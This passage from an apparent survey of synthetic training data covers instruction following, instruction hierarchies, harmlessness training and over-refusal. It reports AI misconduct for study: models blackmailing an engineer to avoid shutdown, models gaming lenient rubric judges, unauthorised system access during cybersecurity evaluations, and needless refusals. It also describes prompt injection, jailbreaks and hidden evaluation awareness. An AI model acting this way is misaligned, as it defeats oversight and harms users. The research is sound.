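Rewritten prompts still tend to resemble the originals. To get more varied prompts, developers give the generator a persona, a short description of an imagined user, since a beekeeper and a nurse will ask for different things. A template in *AIDE* (2024) combines a persona, a topic and an existing prompt into a request for a new prompt with a simple constraint added. *SEQUOR* (2026) describes a longer process, in which a model writes a persona's agenda for the day and then the questions that person might ask during each activity. This process produced 500 personas with 120 user turns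 each for a benchmark, and developers could also use it to write training prompts.

### Constraints that code can check

A harder prompt is of limited use if nobody checks whether the response obeys it. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built from 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. Developers use the same idea to make training data. They take an ordinary prompt, append constraints from a list of templates, and store a checking function for each. A complete record for the tank problem could look like this:

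- Prompt: "A tank holds 180 litres. A hose adds 12 litres a minute and a leak drains 3. How long does the tank take to fill?"
- Constraints: "Answer in exactly two sentences. Use at most 20 words. Do not use the word 'hose'."
- Checking code: one function splits the response at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, and tests whether this gives two sentences. Another splits it at spaces and tests whether there are 20 words or fewer. The last converts it to lower case and searches for "hose". The record passes only if all three tests succeed.
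- Passing response: "The leak cuts the filling rate to 9 litres a minute. The tank is therefore full after 20 minutes."
- Failing response: "The hose adds 12 litres a minute and the leak drains 3. The tank is therefore full after 20 minutes."

The failing response gives the right answer in two sentences and exactly 20 words, but it contains the forbidden word. Preference training would use both responses, while RL needs only the prompt, the constraints and the code.

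Even simple checks are sometimes wrong. A response that mentions "9.0 litres" would fail the sentence test because of the decimal point. The IFEval paper says that very few instructions are completely verifiable, because of edge cases like this one.

### Meeting several constraints at once

Failures compound across constraints as they do across the steps of a reasoning problem. If failures are independent, a model that meets each constraint 90% of the time will meet every constraint in a set of five 59% of the time, and in a set of ten 35% of the time.

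Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, measured this effect by adding one to ten compatible constraints to the same writing tasks. Multiplying the success rates of the individual constraints, measured while the others were present, predicted the rate of meeting all of them with an average error of 4 percentage points at five constraints and 2 at ten. Rates measured one constraint at a time gave predictions that were too high, by 21 points at five constraints and 34 at ten. So each constraint gets harder to meet when there are others, and a model that meets each of five constraints 90% of the time in isolation will probably meet all five less than 59% of the time. In an extreme case from their coding tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet respected a limit on line length 97% of the time when it was the only style rule, and 2% of the time alongside five others.

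Compounding also makes RL harder. Suppose a model meets each of five constraints half the time, and the reward is 1 only for meeting all five. About 3% of responses earn the reward, and 78% of groups of eight contain no success, so those groups provide no training signal under GRPO. A fractional reward, equal to the share of constraints met, avoids this. But *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) calls such a reward ambiguous, since a response that meets three of five constraints scores the same whichever three they are.

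### Overfitting to familiar constraints

By 2025, many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) asked whether these models had learned to follow constraints in general or only the 25 kinds in IFEval. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new constraints, such as writing every nth word in French, using only words whose lengths are prime numbers, nesting brackets five levels deep, and keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

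GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4 on IFEval but 28.9 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute such gaps to overfitting. Some of the gap must also come from IFBench being harder, because they deliberately chose challenging constraints for it.

They then wrote 29 more constraints for training, none of them in IFBench, and combined these with IFEval's. Reinforcement learning, with code checking whether responses met the constraints, raised an intermediate version of Tülu 3 from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. The IFBench gain is more convincing because the model had not trained on that benchmark's constraints.

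The same checks can sort responses into preference pairs. In a controlled comparison on the same prompts, RL beat preference training by 10 points on IFEval, which tests familiar constraints (89.7 to 79.7), but by only 1.3 on IFBench (30.6 to 29.3).

The main remedy for overfitting is more varied training data. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFBench prompts have at most two. Using a wider range of numbers inside a constraint also helped. For example, models trained only on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on a range that covered both.

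Existing instruction-following datasets can be less varied than their size suggests. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) counts 8,887 checkable constraints in about 5,000 prompts from one dataset. Three types account for 72% of them: including a given word or phrase, writing a set number of paragraphs, and beginning the response in a set way.

The amount of data seems to matter more for instruction following than for reasoning, where a thousand selected examples helped a lot. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) finds that training on a smaller, higher-quality subset improved results on knowledge benchmarks, but training on the full dataset gave better results on IFEval.

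### Meeting the constraints and ignoring the question

The response "Tanks are useful. Leaks are annoying." would pass all three checks in the tank record. RL tends to produce responses like this because the reward doesn't depend on answering the question. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and also requires certain keywords, highlighted text and at least 972 words. Their trained model kept repeating the highlighted keywords and never addressed the prices. Tülu 3's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after the training.

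Their remedy adds a reward model, which scores how well a response answers the prompt overall. If V is the reward from the code checks and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
F = V if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. A response that meets the constraints but answers badly now gets a lower reward than one that meets them and answers well. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, while IFEval fell to 86.1, which Pyatkin and colleagues describe as a good balance. But IFBench fell to 30, losing about three-quarters of the gain on new constraints. The run lasted 1,100 steps, and longer training might have recovered some of this loss.

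### Rubrics graded by a model

Code can't check whether a reply is polite, or whether it replaced two hiking trails the user rejected earlier. For these requirements, developers write a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, and have a model grade the reply on each criterion.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li et al., 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick this way. The team first trained one copy of the model to write rubrics, using thousands of examples written by experts. They trained another copy to grade responses, using human judgments, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team then ran RL on human-written prompts with model-written rubrics, giving a reward of 1 only when a response met every criterion.

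| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF (the team's own, 1,645 prompts) | 51.4 | 58.1 |
| MultiChallenge (conversations over several turns) | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| IFEval | 89.9 | 90.0 |

The largest gain was on the team's own benchmark, whose prompts came from the same vendor as the training prompts. The smaller gain on MultiChallenge is probably a better guide to what other developers should expect. A fractional reward gave a lower average on AdvancedIF (53.6) than the all-or-nothing reward, but did better on the multi-turn prompts (64.4 against 56.4). AdvancedIF scores responses all-or-nothing, which may favour a reward of the same form.

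Rubric-based RL can be cheap on a small scale. *Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment with about 320 training prompts in which the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps. But judges are often too generous. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o grade responses against five constraints, it judged that 81.5% met them all, while the figure was 57.4% when they checked with code.

During RL, models learn to exploit a lenient judge. Early in Meta's experiments, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into passing them. He et al. added two criteria to every rubric, one against artifacts such as long self-evaluations and one against responses that are cut off. These criteria and a better-trained judge stopped the problem.

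Judges also make subtler errors. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions and compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger ones. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge in the medical runs, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. The judge often gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion, when it inferred a claim the response never made, or when the response mentioned a related topic instead of the specific point. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of wrong credits stayed at 15–21% with no upward trend.

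A stronger judge does not help when the rubric leaves something out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the same research, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for including something, so adding material was an easy way to score higher. The trained model's answers became more complete, but less concise and less accurate.

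*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that adding criteria that penalise unwanted content can reduce the problem but does not detect it. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to tell when to stop training. They have the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would be to write the same responses without it. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's scores. The training judge's score kept rising until close to the end of every run, so it did not indicate when to stop.

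### Ranking instructions from different parties

A deployed model receives text from several sources. The system message comes from the company that provides the model, the developer message from whoever built the application, and the user message from the person typing. Tool outputs, such as web pages, can also contain instructions, which an attacker may have planted (a prompt injection). An instruction hierarchy specifies which source the model should follow when instructions conflict.

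Models do not reliably learn such a ranking from ordinary training. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over format, wording and style. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and in others the source of the instruction made no difference.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's training data for the order system, developer, user, tool. They define the hierarchy by narrowing down a set of acceptable responses, starting with B₀, all possible responses. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy party i, then

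Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any responses remain, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for a summary in French, the model should write the summary and keep the PIN secret. If the user asks for the PIN, the two instructions conflict and the model should follow the system message. Applied literally, the formula would discard a user's whole message because of one forbidden request. The training in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) aims to make the model reject only the conflicting part and help with the rest.

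To build each task, Guo and colleagues had a model write the higher-priority instruction, the Python code that grades responses, and sample responses that should pass or fail. They kept only tasks whose code sorted the samples correctly, then reviewed those tasks by hand. The instructions were simple, such as "Output must be valid JSON", so that any failures would happen because the instructions conflicted, not because the task was hard. During RL, an attacker model wrote the lower-priority message, tried it on the model in training, and revised it using the results.

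Training GPT-5-Mini on this data raised its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. Human testers who could keep refining their attacks succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. The training also made the model better at following a safety policy placed in the system message. The model's general quality fell modestly, with its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, dropping from 71% to 66%.

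A model can score well on such conflicts by refusing anything that looks suspicious. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as questions about a password that the system message says is not confidential. In a run without these examples, the hierarchy score rose from 0.941 to 0.957, but the score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 0.950 to 0.831.

In the latest work, *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues distinguish goals (what to do) from constraints (limits on how to do it), and find no conflicts between two goals in OpenAI's data or in a similar NVIDIA dataset. They generated 9,544 such conflicts. In one, the system message tells the model to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The right response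 is the user's message, unchanged, inside tags. Short programs carry out both instructions, so each record gets an exact right and wrong response without a judge.

Preference training on these artificial records carried over to realistic tasks, including ones with prompt injections in tool outputs. The ratio of performance under conflict to performance without it rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. Training on the records plus 6,306 of NVIDIA's examples raised the ratio by 18.0 and 10.5 points more than training on those examples alone. But the combined set was 2.5 times as large, so part of that gain may come from the extra data rather than the new type of conflict.

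Chen and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the trained models. In a few cases, the trained models also did better when there was a conflict than when there wasn't, which suggests they had become too defensive. The researchers recommend mixing in examples without conflicts. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder* had already used such a mix, in which a model rewrote only half of the user prompts to contradict the system message.

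## Generating data to teach harmlessness

The right answer to a question about how thieves steal cars depends on the developer's policy, unlike the answer to the tank problem, which is 20 minutes whoever trains the model. OpenAI's models used to refuse requests for advice on wrongdoing, and requests that closely resembled them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer policy, which lets a model give a broad overview of well-known methods but no details that would make a theft materially easier. A training record that answers the car question with a refusal, which was correct under the old policy, is therefore wrong under the new one.

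Harmlessness data has to encode a policy, and faults in the policy end up in the data. When Anthropic assessed a model specification (a document that sets out how a model should behave), it found contradictions and passages with more than one reasonable reading. A developer can follow such a document faithfully and still produce training examples that contradict each other.

### Constitutional AI

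In the early 2020s, developers taught harmlessness mainly by paying people to compare responses, often tens of thousands of times. Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human judgments about harm with 16 written principles. They generated SFT data in five steps:

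1. Give a model trained only to be helpful a prompt designed to elicit harmful content.
2. Have the model critique its own response according to a principle picked at random.
3. Have it rewrite the response in light of the critique.
4. Repeat the critique and the rewriting, with a new principle each time, until there are four revisions.
5. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful responses.

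In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The critique is that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The revised response advises against it and warns of legal trouble. The training record contains only the request and the revised response. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a model wrote another 140,335.

The next stage produced preference data. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a second model judged which was less harmful according to a principle. The team recorded the probability the second model gave each response, so a pair might be labeled "70% A, 30% B". These soft labels worked much better than labels that recorded only the preferred response. When the second model reasoned step by step first, it became almost certain of every choice, and the team had to limit its probabilities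 to between 40% and 60% to stop the trained model from learning extreme responses. The team trained a preference model on these 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward for RL.

Crowdworkers judged the final models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the crowdworkers in this test were told to prefer thoughtful replies to evasive ones, while those who produced the older training labels were not.

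The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when they revised their responses without a critique. Adding principles made the responses more varied but did not improve their harmlessness scores. Too much reinforcement learning made the model harsh or formulaic, and it began telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts.

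### Deliberative alignment

A model trained with Constitutional AI never reads the principles. It has to infer them from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the policy text itself, using models that reason before they answer:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Give it a safety-related prompt along with the policy for that kind of request, and record its reasoning and answer.
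3. Discard poor examples, using a judge model that can also see the policy.
4. Delete the policy from the prompt and run SFT on what remains.
5. Run RL with the same judge supplying the reward.

After the deletion in step 4, the recorded reasoning still refers to rules that are no longer in the prompt, so the model has to learn the rules to reproduce that reasoning. People write the policy, but they don't have to write or label example answers.

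OpenAI reports that o1, its first model trained this way, resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. GPT-4o does not reason before answering, so the data may not account for the whole difference. OpenAI has since adopted the method for its main reasoning models.

Researchers now combine these techniques. The pipeline in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) starts with training on generated documents about a constitution, followed by SFT on answers that a model wrote with the constitution in its context. It ends with 60 steps of RL in which a judge checks each answer against the constitution.

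### Safe completions

OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train o3 either to comply or to refuse, and Yuan and colleagues show that this can work badly. They gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks, which would be equally useful to a criminal however the request was worded. The model answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

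Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the response and not the apparent intent of the request. The SFT data comes from the same procedure as before, except that the model now chooses among three kinds of response. It can answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a brief reason and some alternatives. In RL, one model scores how safe the response is under the policy (s) and another how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

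r = h × s

Suppose a full set of dangerous instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview that points to professional training might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The helpfulness score counts good alternatives and clear explanations as well as direct answers, so the model can earn a reward even when it has to decline. If a user states an intention to hurt someone, the policy still requires the model to refuse, even if the request is only for general information.

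Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The first pair used a training setup like that of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, and was meant to differ only in safety training. The second compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behaviour:

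| Model | Safety score (0 to 1) | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-like, refusal training | 0.87 | 30% |
| o4-mini-like, safe-completion training | 0.90 | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 0.85 | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion training) | 0.90 | 56% |

The human judgments are more convincing than the automatic helpfulness scores, which rose most on malicious prompts, by over 1 point on a scale of 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and general safety advice scores 2, so a model trained to add advice scores higher almost by definition.

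The remaining failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. But the controlled pair showed a small loss of safety on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly less severe.

Other researchers have also tried to make safe responses more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach than OpenAI's. It aims to add explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses.

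### Over-refusal and the base rate

Even a small rate of over-refusal produces many mistakes, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests and 9,900 harmless ones, and refuses 98% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones. It makes 98 correct refusals and 297 wrong ones, so about three out of four refusals are mistakes.

The problem is hard to see in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. With 100 of each, the same model would correctly refuse 98 harmful prompts and wrongly refuse only 3 harmless ones. In the realistic mix, refusing every harmful request would add two correct refusals, while lowering the rate of wrong refusals from 3% to 1% would prevent 198 mistakes. We can't tell from these counts alone which improvement is worth more, since one dangerous answer can do more damage than hundreds of unnecessary refusals.

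Safety data causes many of these mistakes. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harmful training prompt also contains harmless wording. A model that learns to refuse the prompt can learn to treat all of its wording, including the harmless parts, as a cue to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked a small Qwen model during fine-tuning on toxic prompts paired with refusals, and found that the model began to over-refuse early in training.

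Developers can reduce over-refusal by training on pairs of prompts that share a topic and vocabulary but call for different responses. The shared words then don't predict a refusal, so the model has to learn to respond to what the user is asking for. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), both prompts in a pair name the same event or institution. The model should answer the prompt that asks for a factual explanation and refuse the one that asks it to advocate or persuade. Adding these pairs to the training data sharply lowered over-refusal on new borderline prompts, while refusal rates stayed high for the requests the model was meant to refuse. Another developer might well allow the persuasive piece and would need to label the same prompts differently.

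To be useful, the harmless prompt in a pair has to be one that models might refuse. For *The Safety Operator* (2026), researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 generate 200 test pairs. They excluded harmless prompts with an obvious protective purpose, such as requests to explain security measures, because models almost never refuse those. They asked for ambiguous, educational or fictional requests that shared sensitive keywords with the harmful prompt. Models refused about 18–20% of the harmless prompts.

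An over-refusal test measures the share of acceptable prompts that a model refuses. The result depends heavily on how borderline the prompts are, so a rate of 3% on one test may be worse than 18% on another. The test should be paired with a test of harmful prompts, since a model that answers everything never over-refuses. *RefusalBench* (2026) has 141 prompts about biological research and a separate set of 15 that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time. A program grades the responses to those 15 by searching the first 600 characters of each for strong refusal phrases. This check could miss a safe completion that withholds the dangerous detail without using those phrases.

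The program also counts responses that a content filter blocked, which reflect the whole service and not the model alone. Such filters can make a large difference. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent tester, got refusals on nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions it put to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic runs separate classifiers in front of this model, so better harmlessness data for the model would not remove the refusals they cause. Anthropic reports fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but expects its classifiers to keep blocking some benign uses.

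Anthropic's results suggest that a model that is better at refusing harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones, but doesn't have to. On cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

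### Anthropic's response to the blackmail tests

A model acting on its own can also cause harm that nobody asked for. In 2025 Anthropic published tests of this behavior, which it called agentic misalignment. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several developers blackmailed the engineer. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs.

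In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer account of the same research, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the behaviour mainly to a gap in the safety data, which consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model used no tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

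The team then compared several kinds of SFT data. Some used honeypots, scenarios that give the AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned actions in three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | none | 22% |
| Honeypots in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
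| The same, with reasoning about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The weak result for the first set of honeypots is surprising, because every transcript showed an AI turning down a temptation very similar to those in the tests. To get the better responses, the team generated the data with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to act transparently and oppose deception, and deleted those instructions before training. The AI made the same choices but explained them in terms of its obligations.

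The team's "difficult advice" data resembles the tests much less. In these transcripts, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. The AI works through the trade-offs, declines to name a threshold, and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

To generate this data, Claude split Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should think and behave, into sections and invented a scenario for each. It then drafted a user's message, revised it to sound more like a real person, wrote a response, and rewrote the response using the relevant section of the constitution. Skipping the final rewrite raised the rate of misaligned actions to 19%, while skipping the revision of the user's message raised it only to 2%, an increase within the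 margin of error.

The advice data also generalised better. The model trained on it did best on a broader automated assessment of Claude's behaviour, while training on honeypots did not improve results on that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data. Anthropic reports a perfect score on the blackmail test for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also trained Haiku 4.5 on honeypots, so the scores from Opus 4.5 onwards are better evidence that the newer data works.

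A simpler change also helped. The team added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts to its existing RL tasks, which were mostly chats in which someone makes a harmful request. The tools were not useful for the request, and the users' messages stayed the same. The model still improved slightly faster on the honeypot tests, perhaps because it learned that its safety training also applies when tools are present.

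### Documents and stories about intended behaviour

If the model gets its bad expectations from pretraining text, a developer can try to change them with more pretraining-style text. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list about a hundred types of document, divide them into several thousand subtypes, write documents of each subtype, and revise the drafts. These included blog posts, podcast transcripts and papers about the constitution, some of them critical of it. The team also generated fictional stories in which AIs behave well and the narration describes the characters' reasons and feelings.

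Training on a large set of these documents and stories, followed by ordinary chat data, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. The advantage persisted when the team then trained a smaller model with RL on harmlessness tasks. The team does not know what makes the stories effective, and thinks any set portraying AI as kind and ethical might work.

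Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea from the beginning of training. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, and for one of them they made about 1% of the training text synthetic documents in which AIs face high-stakes choices and choose well. They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. In the scenarios that had inspired the documents, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the documents did so 9% of the time. In the other scenarios, the rates were 40% and 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text helped less, lowering the rate from 45% to 31% in the scenarios that had inspired the documents. After identical SFT and preference training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on the documents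 chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

These are multiple-choice questions, and the effect may not extend to what a model does in practice. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests this with about 230,000 of the same documents and a model the size of o4-mini. Training in reasoning followed the documents and included no safety data. On the original questions, the documents about well-behaved AIs still helped, though less than before. On realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did about as well as the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, and did better on one benchmark. On the chat tests, both models matched or beat a model trained on neither set.

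Training on any text about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, whatever behaviour the text describes. A developer needs a control to separate the effect of the values from the effect of the extra text. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) uses one corpus generated from Claude's constitution and, as a control, another generated from a fictional handbook on careful work. The handbook imitates the constitution's structure and tone but contains no ethics and never mentions AI.

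Documents may also need examples to go with them. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that documents can determine what a model learns from examples. The researchers trained two copies of a model on documents about different specifications. One specification explained a set of cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical chats about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions.

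Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment, using simple example conversations and documents about a specification that discusses self-preservation. The rate of misaligned actions fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training only on conversations with reasoning, in the style of deliberative alignment, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. With up to 80,000 conversations, this simpler method matched the full method on Qwen3-32B, so the documents seem most valuable when good examples are scarce. OpenAI's experiment included no examples of aligned behaviour, which may explain part of its negative result.

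The content of the specification also mattered. Li and colleagues compared a list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the reasons for the rules and another that added more detailed rules. Both additions lowered the rate of misaligned actions. For Qwen2.5-32B, explanations cut the rate at which the model twisted a safety rule to justify a harmful act from 20% to 2%, while extra rules cut it to 12%. The finding is consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that reasons matter more than demonstrated actions, but it is not independent confirmation, because Kutasov helped supervise this project too.

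### Inherited blind spots

A generator that misjudges a situation will write bad training data about it. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they filtered their honeypot responses with the preference model Anthropic used in RL than when they used a simpler judge. They believe the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these scenarios. They also chose Claude Sonnet 4 over the more capable Opus 4 to write the advice data, because Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove.

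Using one model for every step makes such errors harder to catch. For *Constitutional adapters*, Claude Opus 5 generated, rewrote and scored the documents. A generator may also pass on traits that no one can detect by reading the data.

A model can write training data that is better than its own behavior if it is given the policy to work from. Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in 22% of the honeypot tests, but training on advice it had rewritten with the constitution in view lowered that rate to about 1%. This works only for problems that the policy covers. Human labelers miss problems too, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did when they rewarded evasion. A sensible check is to have people judge the results without seeing the policy, as OpenAI did for safe completions, because they may notice harms that the policy doesn't cover.

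### Surface patterns

Models may learn what a refusal looks like without learning when to refuse. Over-refusal is one symptom, and o3's opposite answers to two equivalent requests are another. Paired prompts and explained reasons make this superficial learning less likely, and the results for the advice data suggest that models can learn something more general. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, report similar generalisation from RL that targeted beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Their models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including areas outside the training data, and the gains held up under adversarial pressure.

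Training on documents can still produce beliefs that a model states but does not act on. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training tasks to get a high score. Models that learn to reward hack can also become misaligned in unrelated ways. To try to prevent this, Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models described reward hacking favourably, but still became strongly misaligned after learning to do it. Telling the models during RL that reward hacking was acceptable prevented the wider misalignment. Document training predictably taught new associations but was poor at overriding existing ones.

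Kutasov and colleagues have some evidence that their documents did more than teach models to recall the constitution. The models that recalled it best also tended to resort to blackmail least. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Recognising the test

A model might also behave well because it can tell that it is in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models change their safety-related behaviour when they recognise a test, though the size and direction of the change vary by model. Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal this, because knowledge about tests can make a model act more safely even when it never mentions them. The researchers therefore trained a model to leave a marker in its output when it infers that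 it is being evaluated, but not to mention that inference in its reasoning. Other researchers can use the marker to check methods of detecting hidden awareness.

OpenAI raises the same concern about document training, which may make models better at detecting tests without improving their behavior. Anthropic's experiments rule out one version of the problem, because the models that Kutasov and colleagues used had finished pretraining before the company published the blackmail scenario. The scenario could not have appeared in their pretraining data, but the models could still have detected that it was artificial.

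Prompts from real use are harder to recognise as tests. Yuan and colleagues drew the roughly 9,000 prompts in their main evaluation from ChatGPT traffic, so this objection applies less to their results than to the honeypot results. The prompts do not cover agents working alone for long periods, which is where the blackmail problem arose.

Evidence from incidents on real systems is rarer and less reassuring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic explains elsewhere that the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude's belief that it was being tested may have made its behaviour worse in these cases, since breaking into a simulated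 system harms nobody. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. All of these models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often the released products would do the same. But a perfect score on a blackmail test cannot rule out this kind of harm.

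## Generating data to teach answering from retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an answer is judged against passages that a search program, called a retriever, fetches for each question, whereas the harmlessness of an answer is judged against a developer's policy. A true answer still counts as a failure if nothing in the passages supports it, because the user can't check it and the model may have guessed.

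RAG involves six skills that a developer can target with data:

- Rewriting the query. After a question about Apple's chief executive, a user might type "and for Microsoft?" The retriever needs the full question, "Who is the CEO of Microsoft?"
- Judging whether the passages contain the answer.
- Ignoring irrelevant passages.
- Preferring the passages to memory when they conflict, for example when a page names a new chief executive and the model remembers the old one.
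- Citing the passage that supports each claim.
- Abstaining, which means telling the user that the answer is absent.

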